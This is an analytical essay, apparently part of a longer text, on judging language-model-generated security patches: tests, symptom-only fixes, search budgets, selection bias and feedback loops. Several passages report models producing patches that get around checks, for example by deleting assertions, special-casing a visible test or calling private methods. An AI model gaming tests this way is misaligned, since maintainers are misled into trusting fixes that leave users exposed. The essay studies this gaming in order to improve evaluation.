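A repair tool produced a different patch, which kept the sum and added two checks just before the program reads the endpoints as strings. The checks make `range` throw an error if either endpoint is not a string. This patch also stops the crash and passes PHP's existing test suite, which has about 18,700 tests in PVBench.

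With the developers' patch, the call `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but with the generated patch it stops with an error because the first argument is not a string. The developer test makes this call and checks that it prints those ten numbers, so the generated patch fails.

This is the same call that the bug report complained about. Comparing its output with the documented behaviour, instead of only checking for a crash, was enough to expose the bad patch. A maintainer could have worked out the ten numbers from the manual before anyone wrote a patch.

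The generated patch removes the original flaw. The program can no longer read the 9.9 as a string, so an attacker gets an error instead of a crash. But the patch also breaks documented behaviour, because some legitimate calls from PHP programs now get an error too.

Yu and colleagues write that the patch rejects every mixed pair, but in the code they print, the other mixed pairs jump to the branch for numbers before reaching the new checks. If the reading of tag 7 above is right, the patch causes errors only in calls that used to crash. Le and colleagues consider a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature worse than no patch. That is convincing when the vulnerability remains, but this patch removes it, so a site under attack would be better off with the patch than without it.

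### Developer tests

A developer test checks whether the patched program does what the maintainers expected on the inputs they chose. Yu and colleagues found three kinds of developer test in PVBench's 20 C and C++ projects. The kinds differ in where the program's actual behavior is compared with the expected behavior.

For a program that turns input into output, such as PHP, the test compares the output with a stored copy of the expected output. For a library, maintainers write a small program that calls the library's functions and checks the result of each call. HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, used to crash when a program selected part of a data space, removed the space's dimensions and then requested the list of selected blocks. The developer test repeats these steps and requires the last call to return the library's failure code. A patch that returned an empty list and reported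 success would fail this test.

For an interpreter, the test is a script in the interpreted language. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, crashed on the call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The developer test checks that this call raises a `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type. It checks for the same error when the second argument is 123, a value the PoC does not use. The second check makes it harder for a patch to pass by treating `None` as a special case.

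Maintainers often produce the expected result by applying their fix, running the PoC and recording what happens. Several projects, including PHP and LLVM, have scripts for this. The method is convenient, but if the fix gives a wrong answer on the PoC and nobody notices, that answer becomes the expected result.

Developer tests can also reject correct patches. For one flaw in Exiv2, a program that reads the information stored with photographs, the test requires the return code 253, the error message and the printed file details. A patch that safely refused the same file with different wording would fail. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some developer tests may be too narrow, so a failure is a reason to check how the outputs differ. In the PHP case, one output is ten numbers and the other is an error, so there is little doubt that the patch is wrong.

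Sometimes an evaluator rejects a correct patch because the test never runs. An agent used by Le and colleagues correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework for Go, and extended one of the project's existing tests to cover the flaw. The maintainers had changed the same test. When the evaluator tried to add their version, the two edits conflicted, and it recorded the patch as a failure. Le and colleagues now restore such test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' version.

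A patch can pass all four checks and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues compared 1,702 passing patches with the developers' own patches and judged 172 of the passing patches wrong because they got around a check instead of repairing the fault.

### Patches that treat the symptom

A crash shows where the program could not continue, but the mistake may lie much earlier. A patch at the crash site can silence the PoC without correcting that mistake. Patches that miss the cause are common outside security too. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models repair ordinary Java bugs and examined a sample of the results by hand. The largest group of faulty repairs, 45.9%, came from locating the cause incorrectly.

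#### A null check in the wrong function

This Python script crashed CPython:

```python
import ast
del ast.AST._fields
ast.AST(arg1=123)
```

The `ast` module represents Python code as a tree. Each type of node has a `_fields` attribute that lists the names of the node's children. The script deletes this attribute from the basic node type and then tries to create a node with a value called `arg1`.

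The function `ast_type_init` sets up the new node. It looked up `_fields` with a routine meant for optional attributes, which does not report an error if the attribute is missing, so `ast_type_init` continued with a null pointer in place of the list. To check whether `arg1` was in the list, it passed the null pointer to `PySequence_Contains`, a general function that checks whether a collection contains an item, and the crash happened there.

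The generated patch adds a check at the start of `PySequence_Contains` that returns an error if the collection is null. The developers instead changed `ast_type_init` to use a lookup that fails when `_fields` is missing, because Python's documentation requires every concrete node type to have that attribute.

With the generated patch, `ast_type_init` still treats a required attribute as optional. Judging from the code, `ast.AST()` with no arguments would still create a node without the list, because the function then has no name to look up. Other code that relies on the list could fail later. Yu and colleagues warn of related problems but do not demonstrate a second crash. Their experiment shows that the patch passes the PoC and the regression tests but fails the developer test. The security risk seems small, because an attacker who can run the first three lines can already run Python code.

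A check added at the crash site failed validation in PatchAgent's wasm3 example but passed in CPython. The evaluator's result in CPython therefore did not prompt a further search.

Yu and colleagues put a failed patch in the "incorrect root cause" group if it changes a different function from the developers' patch. This rule is practical for sorting patches that have already failed a test, but it would be a poor check of correctness on its own because some flaws can be repaired in more than one place.

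Even a patch that looks defensive can be right. In another CPython flaw, the interpreter reserved space for a list of items, hit an error before filling them all in, and then tried to clean up every item, including those that still held garbage. The generated patch makes the cleanup safe by setting all the items to null at the start. The developers instead had the program record how many items it had filled in and clean up only those. Yu and colleagues accept both patches as functionally correct. The generated one just does more work, because it goes through the whole list.

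In a third case, PHP read outside a table because it didn't account for virtual properties, which have no stored value. The developers' fix explicitly skips virtual properties. The generated patch instead checks that each position is inside the table before reading it. Yu and colleagues judge this patch correct as well, although a reader can't easily tell from it why a position would be outside the table.

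#### An early exit that skips existing code

A function in PHP's XML-handling code fetched a node and used the node's document before checking whether the node existed. If the node was missing, the function crashed before reaching the check. The check had a branch for an existing node and another for a missing one.

The generated patch returns an error value as soon as it finds that the node is missing. This prevents the crash, but the developers' branch for missing nodes never runs. Yu and colleagues recommend moving the faulty line inside the branch for existing nodes, which leaves the other branch intact.

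They classify the generated patch as poor coding practice, which seems too mild. The patch failed the developer test, so the lost branch probably affected the program's behaviour as well as its style. They do not show how the output differed, and nothing suggests that the patch leaves memory open to attack.

#### Buffers that are larger than necessary

A buffer is a block of memory that a program reserves for data. If a program reserves 64 bytes and the PoC makes it write 80, the last 16 bytes land in memory that may hold something else. The right patch calculates the size the data needs or corrects where the program writes. Yu and colleagues found that generated patches often just reserve a much larger buffer.

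If such a patch reserves 4,096 bytes, the PoC's data and everything the existing tests write will fit. But if the attacker controls the length of the data, a 5,000-byte input causes the same overflow.

A larger buffer can also hide a faulty read from the evaluator. AddressSanitizer reports accesses outside reserved memory, but after the patch the extra bytes belong to the buffer. The program may still read past the end of the real data and return whatever those bytes contain, without triggering a report.

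These dangers follow from how memory works, but Yu and colleagues do not present a longer input that defeats one of the patches. They judged the patches by comparing them with the developers' versions. A larger buffer can also be a proper fix, for example when a file format limits a field to 4,096 bytes and the patch reserves that many. A reviewer should be able to find the reason for the new size in the code or the documentation.

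#### Assertions that no longer fire

An assertion is a statement that stops the program if a condition the programmer relied on is false. An outsider who can send an input that triggers one can shut down a service. Of the 209 vulnerabilities in PVBench, 40 are of this kind.

The easiest way to stop the PoC is to delete the assertion. Yu and colleagues found patches that did this, and others that changed a variable just before the assertion so that the condition would hold. In both cases the program continues in a state its programmers assumed was impossible. If later code uses the bad value as an array index, for example, the program can corrupt memory instead of stopping cleanly.

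Yu and colleagues regard these patches as incorrect even though they pass the developer tests, but they do not trace any of them to a later failure. The libtiff patches that reopened an old vulnerability by removing a check are stronger evidence of the danger. Deleting an assertion can be right if its condition was too strict, but the person proposing the patch then has to show that the rest of the program can handle the values the assertion excluded.

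#### An overflow check that the compiler may delete

LLVM is a widely used collection of compiler components. One of its optimizations works out the range of memory a function may access, from a starting offset to that offset plus a size. The offset and size are signed 64-bit numbers, and their sum overflows for extreme values. With signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, 120 + 16 overflows. On most machines the result wraps around to −120, so the range would end before it began.

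The generated patch tries to detect this after the addition. In simplified form:

```cpp
if (size > 0) {
    int64_t end = offset + size;
    if (end > offset)
        return make_range(offset, end);
}
return no_range;
```

If the sum wraps around, `end` is smaller than `offset`, and the function returns no range. But signed overflow is undefined in C++, so compilers may assume that it never happens. The outer condition has already established that `size` is positive. Without overflow, `end` must then be greater than `offset`, so the inner condition is always true and the compiler can delete it. The program would then handle an overflowing input just as it did before the patch.

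The developers used an addition routine from LLVM's own library that is safe when the sum is too large and separately reports any overflow. If the sum overflows, the function returns no range.

Yu and colleagues infer from the rules of C++ that the compiler deletes the check, but they do not show a compiled version of LLVM without it. The patch passed the PoC and the regression tests but failed the developer test, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Whether the check survives depends on the compiler and its settings, so an evaluator that builds without optimization may run a check that the released program doesn't have.

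### Incomplete fixes by maintainers

Human programmers make similar mistakes. The maintainers of PyYAML, a Python library that reads YAML, a text format often used for configuration files, released an incomplete fix for CVE-2020-1747, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The remaining hole, which allowed attackers to run code, has its own entry, CVE-2020-14343.

Wang and colleagues mention two more cases. An incomplete fix in Pillow, an image library, led to CVE-2021-25289, an overflow when decoding TIFF images. Incomplete fixes for earlier vulnerabilities in Django, a web framework, led to CVE-2024-27351, which lets an attacker slow a site down with text that takes extremely long to match against a pattern.

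Wang and colleagues use these cases to argue that evaluators should run real exploits instead of relying on unit tests. Exploits are a better check, but rerunning the original one would probably not have prevented these failures. Before releasing a fix, maintainers usually confirm that the reported attack no longer works. Here they presumably missed a variation on that attack. Fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, can sometimes find such variations.

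These cases also limit how far we can trust a developer test. Le and colleagues include a bug in their collection only if the maintainers' own patch passes all four checks. This is a sensible way to confirm that the tests work, but an incomplete patch by the maintainers would pass too. A generated patch with the same omission would then count as correct, while a more thorough one could fail if its output differed from what the test requires. Three examples can't show how often maintainers leave a fix incomplete or how people compare with language models.

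For each check, the table below lists wrong patches that can pass it and every check above it. The last column describes signs a reviewer can look for in the patch or its output. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove a patch wrong, since correct patches sometimes show them too.

| Check | Question answered | Wrong patch admitted | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched program compile and link? | A change that has no effect on the flaw | The PoC still triggers the flaw |
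| PoC | Does the known attack still work? | A patch that disables the feature under attack | Deleted code, or ordinary inputs that now produce errors |
| Regression tests | Does the behaviour covered by earlier tests survive? | A special case for the PoC | Values from the PoC written into a condition |
| Regression tests | As above | PHP's `range` throwing an error for a mixed pair | An error on a call that the manual allows |
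| Regression tests | As above | CPython's null check in `PySequence_Contains` | A check where the program crashed, with no change where the bad value came from |
| Regression tests | As above | LLVM's overflow check | A signed sum compared with one of the numbers that went into it |
| Developer test | Does the program do what the maintainers expected on the inputs they chose? | An oversized buffer | A larger size with no calculation or documented limit behind it |
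| Developer test | As above | A disabled assertion | A deleted assertion, or a variable changed just before one |
| Developer test | As above | A patch that repeats an omission in the maintainers' own fix | Similar code nearby that the patch leaves unchanged |

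## Deciding how many candidates to try

Trying more candidates makes a repair search more likely to find a patch that passes. This doesn't make the accepted patch for a single bug less trustworthy, but it does make accepted patches less trustworthy across a collection of bugs.

### One bug

Suppose a model makes independent attempts at one bug, with the same prompt each time. Each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a correct patch that passes and a probability *q* of producing a wrong patch that passes. The evaluator rejects everything else, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − *p* − *q*. All of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n*, and the search therefore accepts something with probability

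1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n*

The search returns the patch from attempt *k* if the first *k* − 1 attempts failed and this one passes. The chance that this happens with a correct patch is (1 − *p* − *q*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*. For a wrong patch it is the same expression with *q* in place of *p*. The odds of correct to wrong are *p* to *q* at every attempt, so the first accepted patch is correct with probability

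*p* / (*p* + *q*)

whatever *n* is. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.01, the search accepts a patch 31% of the time after one attempt and 98% of the time after up to ten. In both cases an accepted patch is correct 97% of the time.

If the evaluator never passes a wrong patch, *q* is zero and the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the usual formula for repeated sampling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that this formula requires independent samples and a perfect judge of the results.

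Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that a patch chosen at random from all the accepted ones is correct exactly as often as the first accepted patch. Collecting several accepted patches therefore helps only if the choice among them is based on information that the evaluator did not use.

### A collection of bugs

Suppose an invented set of 100 bugs has 50 easy ones, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.01 as above, and 50 hard ones, with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.02. An accepted patch for a hard bug is then correct only 5% of the time. Al-Maamari's results for different types of flaw showed that real bugs differ widely too. For some vulnerabilities *p* may even be zero, in which case every accepted patch would be wrong.

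With one attempt per bug, the search accepts patches for 50 × 0.31 = 15.5 easy bugs and 50 × 0.021 = 1.05 hard ones on average. That makes about 16.6 patches, 91% of them correct. Allowing more attempts changes the mixture:

| Attempts allowed per bug | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 1.5 | 91% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 37.6 | 5.1 | 88% | 32.5 |
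| 8 | 55.2 | 46.3 | 9.0 | 84% | 37.3 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 73% | 31.1 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 50.5 | 43.5 | 54% | 7.0 |

The chance that an accepted patch is correct stays the same for each bug, but the search runs out of easy bugs. By the twentieth attempt, it has a patch for nearly all of them, so almost every patch it accepts afterwards is for a hard bug and is probably wrong. Raising the limit from 20 to 100 adds about 27 accepted patches, of which only 1.3 are correct.

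Someone who looks only at the number of accepted patches would conclude that the larger budget was a great success.

### A rule for stopping

Usually nobody knows in advance which bugs are easy, but each rejection is evidence that the bug is hard. An attempt at an easy bug is rejected with probability 0.69, and an attempt at a hard one with probability 0.979. By Bayes' rule, each rejection multiplies the odds that the bug is hard by 0.979 / 0.69, or about 1.42. The odds start at 1 to 1 because half the bugs are hard. After seven rejections they are 11.6 to 1, and after eight they are 16.4 to 1.

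Suppose a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, and returning nothing has a value of zero. Another attempt is then worth 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29 on average if the bug is easy, and 0.001 − 0.02 = −0.019 if it is hard. Its expected value is zero when the odds that the bug is hard are 0.29 / 0.019, or about 15.3 to 1. The odds first exceed this after eight rejections, and further rejections only raise them, so the best limit is eight attempts.

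The limit depends heavily on the cost of a wrong patch:

| Cost of a wrong patch, relative to the gain from a correct one | Best limit |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | None |
| 1 | 8 attempts |
| 4 | 4 attempts |
| 10 | 1 attempt |
| 11 or more | Do not search |

The calculation leaves out the expense of running each attempt, and including it would lower the limits further. It also assumes that nobody checks the patches after the search. If a reviewer catches most of the wrong patches, each one caught takes only the reviewer's time, and a longer search becomes worthwhile.

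### Measurements on programming tasks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises in which a model writes a function from a description. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both benchmarks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended tests as held-out tests, and assumed that a program passing the extended tests was correct.

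Their models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna 7B and Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o, the most accurate. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The function passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

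With unlimited attempts, a model eventually produces a passing program for every task where it has any chance of passing the tests. Its accuracy reaches a ceiling equal to the average of *p* / (*p* + *q*) over tasks. This ceiling is about 51% for the invented collection of bugs. Stroebl and colleagues estimated the ceiling for each model and found that weaker models had lower ones on both benchmarks. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so those models could not match it with any number of attempts using the original tests.

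Poor tests on some tasks caused most of this. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong.

In a second experiment on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored zero. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times and averaged the score for every limit up to 200. The best limit was often below 10, even with no points deducted for the attempts themselves, and it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was high enough. With a 4-point penalty, it was 5 or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

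Stroebl and colleagues found the same cause as in the invented example. The model solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never. The easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, and passing programs for the rest were more often wrong. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best limit on attempts was much higher if errors did little harm. They could not explain the difference between models.

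Their appendix contains a model with easy and hard tasks, much like the one above. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total, and the tests rejected 75% of wrong programs. With these numbers, the stopping rule gives a limit of three attempts if a wrong program costs 0.7, two if it costs 1, one if it costs 2 and none if it costs 10. (In their formula for the value of the *k*th attempt, the chance of getting that far uses the updated odds where it should use the original ones. The error changes the size of the value but not its sign, so the best limit stays the same.)

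Copying the figure of 10 into a search for vulnerability fixes would be a mistake. The limits are low because the easy exercises are very easy, which makes even a few failures strong evidence that a task is hard. If the easy bugs in the invented collection had a tenth of their chances, *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.001, a rejection would be weak evidence about the kind of bug, and the best limit would be 42 attempts instead of eight. Stroebl and colleagues also did not establish how much harm a wrong program does in any real setting, though they note that it may be far greater where a bug becomes an exploitable vulnerability.

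### Planning from a small trial

Iyengar's study appeared in October 2026 and reanalyses public data from 26 models and 175 agent systems. Its formula for success with one model is

(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

where *s* is the chance that the evaluator accepts an attempt, *a* is the chance that the attempt is both accepted and correct, and *N* is the number of attempts. In the notation used above, *a* is *p* and *s* is *p* + *q*.

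This quantity never falls as *N* grows, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. It never falls because Iyengar scores a wrong answer and no answer both as zero, so another attempt can't lower the score. That scoring is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a vulnerability, where a wrong patch can do more harm than no patch. The scoring in Stroebl and colleagues' second experiment suits vulnerabilities better.

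The formula needs values for *a* and *s*, which vary from task to task. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Software issues vary in a similar way. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from Python projects, 26 went unresolved by all 175 agent systems.

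Iyengar therefore starts with a trial on tasks whose correct answers are known, usually with 32 attempts at each. A program called SPLIT fits the formula to the results and chooses the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking for a given budget. On tasks outside the trial, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

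The experiment closest to software repair used 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 SWE-bench issues. A language model estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more. But here too, the share of resolved issues doesn't reflect the benefit of blocking a wrong patch, so someone repairing vulnerabilities might want the filter even with one attempt.

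A maintainer could run a similar trial on past vulnerabilities, holding out the developer tests to identify wrong patches. They would need to repeat the trial for each new model. When Iyengar used only the oldest SWE-bench systems for a small trial, every forecasting method badly underestimated what the later systems would achieve.

### Wrong patches from stronger models

A new model can also change how often wrong patches pass. Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong HumanEval programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by this pass rate. The same pattern appeared on MBPP and in the 80,403 programs Iyengar ran for CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual inputs, which a small test suite rarely includes.

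Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Stronger models can do better on the first measure and worse on the second. Suppose Vicuna and GPT-4o each write 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct for Vicuna and 900 for GPT-4o, and that all correct programs pass. At the measured rates, about 14 of Vicuna's 900 wrong programs would also pass, making up 12% of its passing programs. For GPT-4o, 31 of the 100 wrong programs would pass, but they would make up only 3% of its passing programs.

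So a stronger model is normally the better choice because it is right more often, but that advantage disappears on a hard bug that neither model can fix. If the same rates applied there, each attempt by the stronger model would be about 20 times as likely to end in a wrong fix being accepted. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the rate for current models on vulnerability patches could be quite different.

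### Dividing a budget among bugs

A maintainer with many open bugs must also decide which ones deserve more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs and found at least 13 that divide it using repeated attempts.

Bae starts from the value of one more attempt. If a bug has already been allotted *k* attempts and the evaluator is perfect, the next one raises the chance of success by

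*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*

which is the chance that the first *k* fail and the next succeeds. This value is highest at *p* = 1 / (*k* + 1) and falls on both sides. After nine attempts, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points for a bug with *p* = 0.1. It adds only about 0.1 for a bug with *p* = 0.5, which the first nine have almost certainly fixed, and also about 0.1 for one with *p* = 0.001, which is nearly hopeless. The best plan therefore gives most attempts to bugs of middling difficulty and few or none to the hopeless ones.

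Following this plan requires some idea of which bugs are hopeless. Bae tested several methods on the hardest set of mathematics problems, with a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. Trying the unsolved problems in turn solved 14% of the set. Estimating difficulty from a related model's past results on the same problems raised this to 27%. Without such a record, no method Bae tried did much better than taking turns, and difficulty ratings from strong language models that had read the problems helped very little. A newly reported vulnerability has no such record, but a project that reruns its search with each new model has one for the bugs still open.

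Accepting wrong answers can eliminate almost all of the gain, as Bae found by simulating an evaluator that passes 5% of them. In 16 attempts, such an evaluator passes at least one wrong answer for 56% of the problems the model cannot solve, and each of these then leaves the pool as if the model had solved it.

### Choosing the highest score

Some evaluators return a graded score, such as a model's rating of a patch, and the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate. This favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck.

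Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. If quality has variance *v* and error has variance *e*, the scores are normal with variance *v* + *e*. Let *M* be the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *M* is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. It never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) and gets closer to it as *n* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result to analyse this kind of selection.

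The winning score averages *M* × √(*v* + *e*). Under these assumptions, quality accounts on average for a fraction *v* / (*v* + *e*) of any score, and error for the rest. The winner's average quality and average error are therefore

quality = *M* × *v* / √(*v* + *e*)

error = *M* × *e* / √(*v* + *e*)

A randomly chosen candidate has an average error of zero, but the winner's is positive because a lucky error helps a candidate win. If *v* and *e* are both 1, the best of 100 candidates scores 3.55 on average, half from quality and half from error. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the winner's quality from 1.09 to 1.77, but its error rises by the same amount, so its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Scoring the winner again with a fresh, independent error would remove this bias, as Gideoni and colleagues saw when their winning scaffolds lost accuracy on new questions.

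In this calculation, quality never falls as the search gets longer. It can fall if the scores of wrong candidates vary more than those of correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this case. Say correct candidates have scores with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. In a comparison of two, the correct candidate wins 80% of the time. Among *n* candidates, the highest correct score is roughly 1.5 + √(2 ln *n*) and the highest wrong score roughly 1.5 × √(2 ln *n*). The wrong one catches up when √(2 ln *n*) = 3, at about 90 candidates. In general, this happens near

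*n** = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Beyond that point, a longer search increasingly selects wrong candidates. The formula is a rough guide, partly because it ignores how many candidates are correct and how many are wrong. If correct candidates are rare, the search reaches that point sooner.

Yano and colleagues checked the assumptions on scores from six reward models, which are trained to rate answers. They used problems from mathematics, formal proofs and competition programming, with 10,000 answers for each problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. Their stopping rule fits two normal curves to the scores so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. It stops once the number of candidates reaches the estimated *n**, but never before 32.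 In tests with a reward model especially prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy on the data sets where long searches lowered it, but not on those where accuracy kept rising with more candidates.

The share of tests a patch passes is also a graded score, but it cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot distinguish between candidates that pass every test. Iyengar proves that the result of a long search then depends only on the share of correct candidates among those with the top score. For a test suite, this share is again *p* / (*p* + *q*), so partial credit does not raise the ceiling as long as the attempts are independent.

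### When attempts are not independent

Repeating the same prompt gives independent attempts at a particular bug if the model chooses its words at random each time, even if it keeps making the same mistake. A repeated mistake just means that *p* is low for that bug and, if the mistake passes the tests, that *q* is high. The error comes from applying average values of *p* and *q* to every bug.

Attempts are not independent when the search uses earlier ones to write new ones, as PatchAgent and EvolRepair do. *p* and *q* then change from one attempt to the next, and so does the chance that an accepted patch is correct. Test output might help the model diagnose the bug, or help it pass the tests without fixing anything. Bae's model excludes such retries, but a whole chain of revisions can count as one attempt if each chain starts afresh. Someone running ten separate PatchAgent sessions could therefore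 use the formulas with *n* = 10, where *p* is the chance that a session ends with a correct patch being accepted and *q* is the chance that it ends with a wrong one being accepted.

Switching models gives less variety than one might hope. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same problems, and each solves 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 percentage points from combining the two, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures were unrelated.

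Evaluators can also miss the same errors. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors had less in common, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than a single judge did.

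### What a stronger evaluator changes

Better checks can raise *p* / (*p* + *q*) for each bug by lowering *q*, whereas more attempts leave it unchanged. Suppose new tests catch nine in ten of the wrong patches that used to pass in the invented collection, while still passing every correct patch. Then *q* falls to 0.001 for easy bugs and 0.002 for hard ones. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit rises from 8 attempts to 17.

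| Evaluator | Attempts allowed per bug | Accepted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 55.2 | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Original | 100 | 94.0 | 50.5 | 43.5 |
| Stronger | 17 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 1.8 |
| Stronger | 100 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 8.8 |

With the stronger evaluator, the search finds as many correct patches in 17 attempts as it did in 100 with the original evaluator, and it accepts about 2 wrong patches instead of 44. If it makes 100 attempts with the stronger evaluator, it also finds more correct patches than it did with the original, because a wrong patch is less likely to end the search before the model produces a correct one.

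Stricter checks may also reject some correct patches, which lowers *p*. As long as *q* falls by a larger factor, accepted patches become more trustworthy, and the search can make up for the lost patches with more attempts. But if the evaluator rejects every correct patch for a bug, for example because a test requires the exact wording of an error message, more attempts can only produce wrong acceptances.

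The model's ability sets the other limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from imperfect selection depends jointly on the evaluator's error rates and how well the model's attempts cover the good answers. If the model never writes a correct patch for a bug, even a perfect evaluator can only reject every attempt.

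## Deciding what the search may see

In an independent attempt, a wrong patch passes only if the tests happen to miss its mistake. Feedback makes this more likely. When the model receives test output, it rewrites whatever failed and has no reason to change the rest. After a few rounds the patch passes the tests, but it may be no better than before on other inputs. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Selection has a similar effect even if the model never reads a test, because the search builds on the candidates that score best.

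Whoever sets up the search therefore has to divide the tests into visible tests, whose content or results guide the search, and held-out tests, which are used only to evaluate what the search returns.

### Refining patches against a visible test

Smith and colleagues showed in 2015 that patches from older tools often failed held-out tests. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025) asked whether patches from language models do too. They used 449 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the repair system Agentless wrote a patch, and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a visible test from the problem description. A patch passed if the visible test failed on the original code and succeeded on the patched code. The project's own tests served as held-out tests.

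With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the held-out tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the visible test, and 58 of them (33.0%) failed the held-out tests. Agentless wrote these patches without e-Otter++'s tests, so the percentages are the share of patches that pass a generated test but are still bad, before any feedback.

Ahmed and colleagues then refined the patch-and-test pairs that had not passed, 220 of them for Claude. In each round, the model received the code, the test and the output, decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and rewrote the faulty one. If the pair still didn't pass, the program kept the new version only if its reward was higher. The reward had three equal parts: whether the test failed on the original code, whether it passed on the patched code, and what share of the changed lines it ran. The loop ended when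 the pair passed or after 15 rounds.

Refinement gave Claude 22 more passing pairs. Of the resulting 251 pairs, 64 (25.5%) failed the held-out tests. These totals imply that 14 of the new pairs failed, which matches the paper's text, but its table of refined pairs lists 15. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 new pairs failed, raising the overall failure rate from 33.0% to 35.9%.

One such patch was for a bug in the astronomy library astropy, which sometimes turned double quotation marks into single ones when they enclosed an empty string. After refinement, the patch called a text-replacement function three times just to satisfy the visible test. Ahmed and colleagues also saw patches that used private methods to pass tests, which they consider a security risk.

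An obvious remedy is to hide the test from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in two steps, first hiding the test and then also the additional information, such as the suspected faulty line:

| Model | Information shown during refinement | New passing pairs | Failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and additional information | 22 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Additional information only | 18 | 13 |
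| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neither | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Test and additional information | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Additional information only | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Neither | 16 | 11 |

Across both models, hiding everything reduced the wrong patches from 28 to 19 and the correct ones from 16 to 11. Both fell by about a third, so an accepted patch was no more likely to be correct than before. The model still learned whether each patch had passed, and the loop still kept the ones that passed. The samples are too small to show whether hiding the test makes a modest difference.

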